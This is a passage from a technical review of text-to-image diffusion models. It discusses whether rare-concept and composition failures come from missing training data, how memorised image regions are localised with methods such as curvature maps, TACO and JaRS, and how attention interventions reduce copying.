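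The most informative test is to change the input or the activations, leave the weights alone, and see whether the concept appears. If it appears with many different samples of starting noise, the model must already have had most of what it needed. For example, the model that set every clock to 10:10 could show other times when it was given a drawing of the dials. If the change was found by searching, the same amount of searching should fail for a concept that the model can't have learned. This check is needed because Kowalczuk and colleagues found that a long enough search for embeddings can make Stable Diffusion reproduce almost any picture.

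A failed search is harder to interpret, because a better method might still succeed. The case for missing data becomes stronger if several methods fail and a change to the training data then fixes the problem. Even that isn't conclusive, because further training can also strengthen the link between a word and an image that the model could already draw. *LongCat-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes training small LoRA corrections on a limited number of examples of rare concepts, using them to generate more, and adding these synthetic images to the main model's training. It reports better results on rare concepts, but it is hard to say whether the LoRAs taught the original model something new or made an existing ability easier to use.

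Steering of this kind also needs example pictures, which may not exist for an unusual request. Other methods use only text. *ADAPT* (2026) describes one, R2F, in which GPT-4o suggests a related but more common concept and the sampler alternates between the rare and common prompts. *Score Replacement with Bounded Deviation for Rare Prompt Generation* (2025) suggests that this works because the score for a rare prompt is often close to the score for a related common one. The common prompt can therefore establish most of the picture before the rare one adds the unusual part. When such a method succeeds, the model already had the ability to produce the concept, since the method gave it no new pictures to learn from.

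*Rare Concept Generation via Counterfactual Inference in Diffusion Models* (2026) isolates rare attributes by comparing a prompt like "a hairy frog is sitting on top of a spotted lizard" with "a frog and a lizard". Its method struggles with abstract words such as "aura", for which it is also harder to judge whether a picture is correct. *Concept Guidance* (2026) reports that amplifying the layers most relevant to a concept corrects misspelled text and malformed hands without any training, so at least some malformed hands come from models that can already draw hands correctly.

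### How many failures could each explain?

Nobody seems to have tested a representative sample of failures in this way, so there is no overall figure. But the counts in *Failure Atlas* limit how many of Stable Diffusion 1.5's failures a missing concept could explain. In 133,850 of the 247,430 failures, or 54%, the model had passed with the noun and each attribute separately and failed only when the prompt included both attributes, so it had clearly learned those parts. The training data may well lack the exact combination, but that isn't enough to cause a failure, because the model passed 56% of its two-attribute tests and most of those combinations must be rare too.

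The other 46% could come from missing concepts, or from attributes that the training images never show on a particular object. That figure is an upper limit, since steering might reach many of these cases.

The share of failures that can be fixed without retraining is a lower limit on how many occur because the prompt doesn't bring out what the model has learned. *Imbalance in Balance* trained a model on 31 million images, then applied Attend-and-Excite, which strengthens attention to the main objects. Success on a test of unusual pairs rose only from 46.2% to 48.4%. Retraining the model on the same images, with more weight on those that were hard for it to denoise without a prompt, raised success to 62.9%. On pairs that included a rare concept, the scores were 44% originally, 44.5% with Attend-and-Excite and 57% with retraining.

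Baek and colleagues had much more success with FLUX. By changing its activations, they fixed about 58% of the failures on prompts with two objects and about 27% on prompts with six. Interventions can therefore fix anywhere from almost none to more than half of the failures, depending on the model, the method and the kind of prompt. The low figures come from unusual pairs and rare concepts, where we would expect the training data to matter most, but the method used there only adjusts attention. Steering with example pictures might fix more.

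## Can the inside of a model predict a failure and help repair it?

A correct explanation of a failure should help people predict or repair it. Prediction means using the model's internal signals to recognise a bad picture or a prompt likely to produce one, while repair means changing something so that the picture comes out better. Researchers have made much more progress with prediction than with repair.

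### Finding the copied part of a picture

The size of a prompt's effect on the denoiser almost perfectly identifies prompts that lead to copies. But it is a single number for the whole picture, so it doesn't show which parts are copied in a template copy, which may combine a copied room with a new carpet. *Localizing Memorized Regions in Diffusion Models via Coordinate-Wise Curvature Differences* (Kim and Lee, 2026) introduces a way to find the copied pixels.

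Suppose a model could finish the same noisy picture many times. A memorised pixel would have the same colour every time, whereas an ordinary one would vary. The probability of the picture therefore has a sharp peak at the memorised colour, and curvature measures how sharp the peak is. For a bell-shaped distribution with standard deviation s, the curvature of the log-probability is 1/s², so a pixel with s = 0.1 has 100 times the curvature of one with s = 1. In a noisy picture, the relationship is

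variance of pixel i = (σ²/α²) · (1 − σ² · h_i)

where h_i is the curvature at pixel i, and α and σ are the amounts of image and noise. The variance reaches zero when h_i = 1/σ².

Measuring each pixel separately matters because the total number of independent ways a picture can vary can be misleading. Kim and Lee give the example of two 64-by-64-pixel pictures that can each vary in 64 independent ways. In the first, the variation changes the pose and lighting of the whole scene. Only the second looks like a template copy, because its variation is confined to a patch of 8 by 8 pixels and the rest is fixed.

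However, high curvature alone doesn't prove copying. If the prompt specifies a black background, the background pixels have to be black whether or not the model memorised anything. Kim and Lee therefore subtract the curvature that the same model gives without a prompt. Near the end of sampling, the black background is already visible in the noisy picture, so the curvature it causes should be nearly as high without the prompt and mostly cancel out. The extra curvature from a memorised sofa remains, because without a prompt the model has to cover every kind of picture and fits individual training images more loosely. A version of the model from earlier in training can serve as the baseline for a similar reason.

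Kim and Lee compared their maps with known masks of the copied regions in template copies from Stable Diffusion 1.4. Each map's score was the area it shared with the mask, divided by the area covered by either. Marking the whole picture as copied scored 0.56, and raw curvature scored only 0.59. Subtracting the prompt-free baseline raised the score to 0.90, and subtracting the curvature of version 1.1 raised it to 0.92. An earlier method based on attention maps scored 0.75.

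Subtracting the baseline matters just as much for recognising memorised prompts. With a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of ordinary prompts, raw curvature identified 8% of the memorised ones, and subtracting the baseline raised this to 98%. Kim and Lee also prove that, on average over prompts, the squared difference between the scores with and without a prompt equals the difference in curvature. This helps explain why the older measure of a prompt's effect works so well.

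The method finds only material copied in the same position, so it misses a memorised face or artistic style that appears in many different poses.

### TACO and JaRS

*TACO* (Gu, Wang and Wang, 2026) is one of two later methods that improve the maps. It keeps the prompt-free baseline but measures the curvature at each of the last two sampling steps, smooths each map without blurring across edges in the picture, and combines the two maps. Using only the last step reduced the score on Stable Diffusion 1.4 from 0.942 to 0.936, so the earlier step adds little.

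*JaRS* (Mahajan, Nandan and colleagues, 2026) removes the baseline. It examines how a pixel's denoised value responds to every noisy pixel around it, as well as to its own noisy value. In a smooth wall, a denoiser might average 100 neighbouring pixels, giving each pixel a weight of only 0.01 in its own result. This is hard to distinguish from the zero weight of a memorised pixel. But the 100 weights add up to 1, whereas for a memorised pixel they add up to about zero.

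They make this exact for a region of N pixels that all have the same unknown brightness, with variance τ². Each weight is g/N, and the weights add up to

g = N·α²·τ² / (σ² + N·α²·τ²)

With N = 100 and α = σ = 1, an ordinary region with τ = 1 has individual weights of 0.0099 and a sum of 0.99. A nearly memorised region with τ = 0.05 has individual weights of 0.002 and a sum of 0.20. The individual weights are close to zero in both regions, but the sums differ widely. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the median sum was 0.89 outside the copied regions and 0.41 inside them.

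The two methods' scores aren't directly comparable, because Gu and colleagues tested on all the prompts and Mahajan and colleagues on a balanced, held-out subset. But both teams also tested Kim and Lee's prompt-free subtraction, which gives a rough common reference.

| Images | TACO | Subtraction, in TACO's test | JaRS+ | Subtraction, in JaRS+'s test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, template copies | 0.942 | 0.907 | 0.969 | 0.900 |
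| Stable Diffusion 2.1, template copies | 0.957 | 0.938 | 0.980 | 0.943 |
| Version 1.4, with ordinary images added | 0.926 | 0.907 | 0.983 | 0.950 |
| Version 2.1, with ordinary images added | 0.923 | 0.908 | 0.989 | 0.967 |

JaRS+ improved on the reference by more than TACO did in every row, so it is probably the more accurate method for template copies. It is less reliable when the test includes copies of whole images. On a mixture of all three kinds, it scored 0.931 against the subtraction's 0.945 on version 1.4, and 0.850 against 0.951 on Realistic Vision.

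Unlike TACO, JaRS doesn't need a model that can run with and without a prompt. But it works only at intermediate noise levels, and at the last step its map was no better than marking the whole picture as copied. Mahajan and colleagues used labelled copies to choose the step. Plain studio backgrounds can also produce low sums, so JaRS+ adds an initial check for whether a picture contains any copied material. Without that check, its score on version 1.4 with ordinary images fell from 0.983 to 0.619, and the problem that the baseline was meant to solve partly returned.

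The advantage of JaRS is clearest in a model without prompts. Mahajan and colleagues trained a diffusion transformer on 70,000 faces, a tenth of them with a watermark and 20 of them repeated 100 times each. On the full mixture, JaRS+ scored 0.928, while subtracting an earlier version of the model scored 0.872. Developers rarely release earlier versions, and the choice of version can matter. With Kim and Lee's original settings, the score on watermarks was 0.50 using a version from a tenth of the way through training, but 0.24 using one from three quarters of the way through.

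### Using the map to remove a copy

A map shows which part of the picture to change but not how to change it. Mahajan and colleagues combined their map with a remedy by Wen and colleagues, which adjusts the prompt's embeddings until the prompt has less effect on the first denoising step. They applied the remedy only inside the marked region, replaced the starting noise there, and kept the rest of the picture fixed.

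On 278 template copies from version 1.4, the ordinary remedy left 20.5% copied. Restricting the remedy to the marked region left 12.2% copied and reduced a measure of visual change outside the copied area from 0.69 to 0.22. The repair is less local than it may seem, since the marked region covered 65% of the picture on average.

A more accurate map made little difference. With a map from Kim and Lee's method, the share of copies was again 12.2%, although JaRS did better on a second test for copying, at 14.7% against 17.3%. The new noise contributed much more to the repair, since keeping the original noise inside the region raised the share from 12.2% to 34.5%.

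On version 2.1, the repair appeared to leave only 2.5% of the copies, but that test checked only for the original image. Many of the prompts for this version come from one carpet company, and the model often switched to another memorised carpet picture, which the test missed. When Mahajan and colleagues compared each result with all 57 known templates, the figure rose to 15.5%. For a remedy that inserts random words into the prompt, it rose from 9.1% to 73.7%.

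### Weakening attention to trigger words

Zhao and colleagues intervened in the attention layers through which the text influences the image. At each step, their method finds the tokens that receive unusually strong attention and reduces their attention scores before the softmax. The trigger tokens differ between prompts, so the method identifies them separately for each prompt. The table shows average SSCD similarity to the training image and a CLIP score for how well the generated image matches the prompt.

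| Images | Similarity before | Similarity after | Match to prompt before | Match to prompt after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Version 1.4, exact copies | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.346 | 0.282 |
| Version 1.4, template copies | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.219 | 0.185 |
| Version 2.0, template copies | 0.74 | 0.19 | 0.215 | 0.184 |
| Version 3.0, weaker copies | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.213 | 0.185 |

For exact copies, the loss in quality is smaller than it looks, because a training photograph fits its own caption unusually well. Version 1.4 scores 0.299 for match to the prompt on a sample of its training captions, and 0.282 is only about 6% below that. Zhao and colleagues chose the settings that reduced copying most while keeping the match above a minimum. A gentler setting kept the match at 0.299 and still lowered the similarity score to 0.21. On 200 prompts that don't produce copies, the method had no statistically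 significant effect on quality.

Template copies in version 1.4, however, still had an average similarity of 0.53, which is above the threshold many studies use for a copy. Adding a second term that pushes the picture away from the model's original prediction lowered this only to 0.52. For exact copies, the same term lowered similarity from 0.11 to 0.08, but the match to the prompt fell to 0.266.

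Joo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Memorization Mitigation in Diffusion Models*, tried to reduce the loss by spreading attention more evenly over the tokens, then amplifying the words that describe the picture and weakening the padding. At similar levels of copying, the pictures could match their prompts better. Settings chosen on Stable Diffusion also reduced template copying in DeepFloyd IF without further adjustment.

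Zhao and colleagues also tested how narrowly such a repair can be targeted. In memorised prompts, attention to the end marker was strongest in the middle and early blocks of the U-Net, and weakening attention only in those blocks worked better than weakening it everywhere. But when they restricted the repair further, to the heads that focused most on the trigger, similarity for exact copies fell no lower than about 0.3, compared with about 0.1 when they treated every head in those blocks.

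None of this removes the image from the weights. Anyone who has the model can turn the remedy off, and pruning the part of the model that appears to store a memorised image has also proved reversible.

### Predicting which combinations will fail

For compositional errors, the first question is whether the text encoder gives any warning. In an experiment with "a blue pizza" and similar prompts, Wu and Summa (2026), in *Where to Look Is Not How to Fix*, tried to predict a prompt's embedding h from the separate embeddings of its attribute, its object and the surrounding words. Their measure is based mainly on the relative error of the prediction ĥ:

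R = ‖h − ĥ‖ / ‖h‖

A large R means the encoder represents the combination in a way that its parts don't predict. Wu and Summa calculated R for 216 pairs of prompts. Each pair described the same object, once with a common attribute and once with a rare one. R perfectly separated the common combinations from the rare ones in the text encoders of Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3, before any denoising.

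The perfect separation is weaker evidence than it appears, because the researchers chose the second prompt in each pair to be rare, and word frequency alone scored 0.79, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They also fitted the prediction rule to the common prompts, which makes a small error on those prompts more likely. Within the rare group, higher values went with more frequent attribute errors in the finished pictures, with a correlation of 0.68. This is better evidence, and it suggests that the measure can partly predict which pictures will fail.

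To repair failures on rare combinations, Wu and Summa trained small corrections that made their embeddings more like those of common ones. The prediction error fell, but the colour hit rate (the share of pixels in the object's region that have the requested colour) didn't improve. It stayed the same on seven prompts and fell by 0.068 on another six. Changing cross-attention inside the image network raised the rate on those six prompts by 0.027.

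Each result has a p-value of 0.031, the lowest possible for this test with six prompts, because all six changed in the same direction. But an increase of 0.027 is fewer than three extra pixels per hundred, which few people would notice. Checks with other masks and with the background colour also did not settle whether the change repairs the object or only shifts the colour slightly.

Wu and Summa found a similar mismatch within the U-Net. They measured how closely attention to the colour word overlapped with attention to the object. This overlap differed most between common and rare prompts in the deepest block of the network's first half, but strengthening attention to the colour word there had no detectable effect. Strengthening it in the second half, where the network expands the grid again, raised the colour hit rate by 0.006 in SDXL and 0.008 in Stable Diffusion 1.5, on 52 prompts. Neither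 increase remained significant after correcting for the number of blocks tested. A direct comparison of the two places favoured the later one in SDXL (p = 0.003) but was inconclusive in Stable Diffusion 1.5.

### Repair during training

In *ORCA*, Hemmat and colleagues changed the training because they think the image network makes poor use of what the text encoders supply. They did not search for failures, although the paper's full title mentions "hunting compositional failures". Their results by category help show whether the repair fits their diagnosis of the image network. REPA, in the table, is an older method that also trains the image network to match DINOv2's features, but in the same way for every prompt.

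| GenEval category (150,000 training steps) | Ordinary training | REPA | ORCA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One object | 0.516 | 0.638 | 0.634 |
| Two objects | 0.038 | 0.040 | 0.061 |
| Counting | 0.116 | 0.116 | 0.159 |
| Colour of one object | 0.431 | 0.620 | 0.638 |
| Position | 0.025 | 0.050 | 0.073 |
| Colours of two objects | 0.023 | 0.030 | 0.068 |

Compared with ordinary training, ORCA improved the model most at drawing and colouring single objects, and REPA accounts for nearly all of that improvement. The gains in position and in the colours of two objects are larger only in proportion to the original scores. The comparison with REPA is better evidence for the diagnosis, because ORCA's advantage over it lies mainly in counting and in prompts with several objects. Even with ORCA, the model gave two objects the right colours in fewer than 7% of cases. Hemmat and colleagues trained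 each version only once, so some of the smaller differences may be chance.

The extra objective worked best when applied at the eighth of 24 blocks. At the last block, which is closest to the finished picture, training collapsed and the overall GenEval score was only 0.054.

### Seeing a fault and fixing it

Wu and Summa conclude that the place where a fault is easiest to see is not necessarily where a change helps most. The results on copying partly support this. A more accurate map hardly improved the repair, and treating only the most suspicious attention heads left more copying than treating all of them.

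A repair can also work in the same place where the failure is visible. Weakening attention worked best in the blocks where copying was most visible. Sobieski and colleagues found that malformed hands had an unusually high local dimension, and that lowering it removed more than two thirds of the malformed hands. Measurements had linked locality to the ability to draw more objects, and enforcing locality helped Bradley's models do so. It is therefore reasonable to try a repair where a diagnostic signal appears, but the repair can only be judged by the finished pictures.

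Wu and Summa's result also depends on the correction's training objective. They trained it to minimise the prediction error, which may be a symptom of rare combinations rather than the cause of the wrong colour. WiCLP, which they cite, also changes the text embeddings but trains the change on the denoising task, and it improves attribute binding. The text encoder can therefore be a good place for a repair if the training rewards better pictures.

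Six prompts and two old U-Nets are weak evidence that the second half of the network is the right place to intervene. The effects there are tiny and concern only colour. Wu and Summa also didn't test a diffusion transformer, which has no contracting and expanding halves, so their map of the U-Net can't simply carry over. The evidence is stronger for the narrower claim that a better diagnostic score doesn't guarantee a better picture, because one clear counterexample is enough. The six prompts on which the embeddings improved and the colours got worse are such a counterexample, although a small one.

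Tests on newer models have been limited. Only 39 of Webster's 500 prompts gave even a moderate similarity of 0.3 in Stable Diffusion 3, so the success of weakened attention in that model is little evidence about strong copying. Baek and colleagues' work on FLUX is more informative about composition, because changing the network's key vectors restored many missing objects but barely improved colours. However, they did not compare this intervention with an equally well-trained change to the text embeddings, so we cannot separate the effect of where they intervened from the effect of the method they used.

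Wu and Summa suggest an easier test for U-Nets. Attend-and-Excite normally corrects attention throughout the network. If they are right, applying it only in the second half should work at least as well, and applying it only in the first half should do nothing or make the pictures worse.
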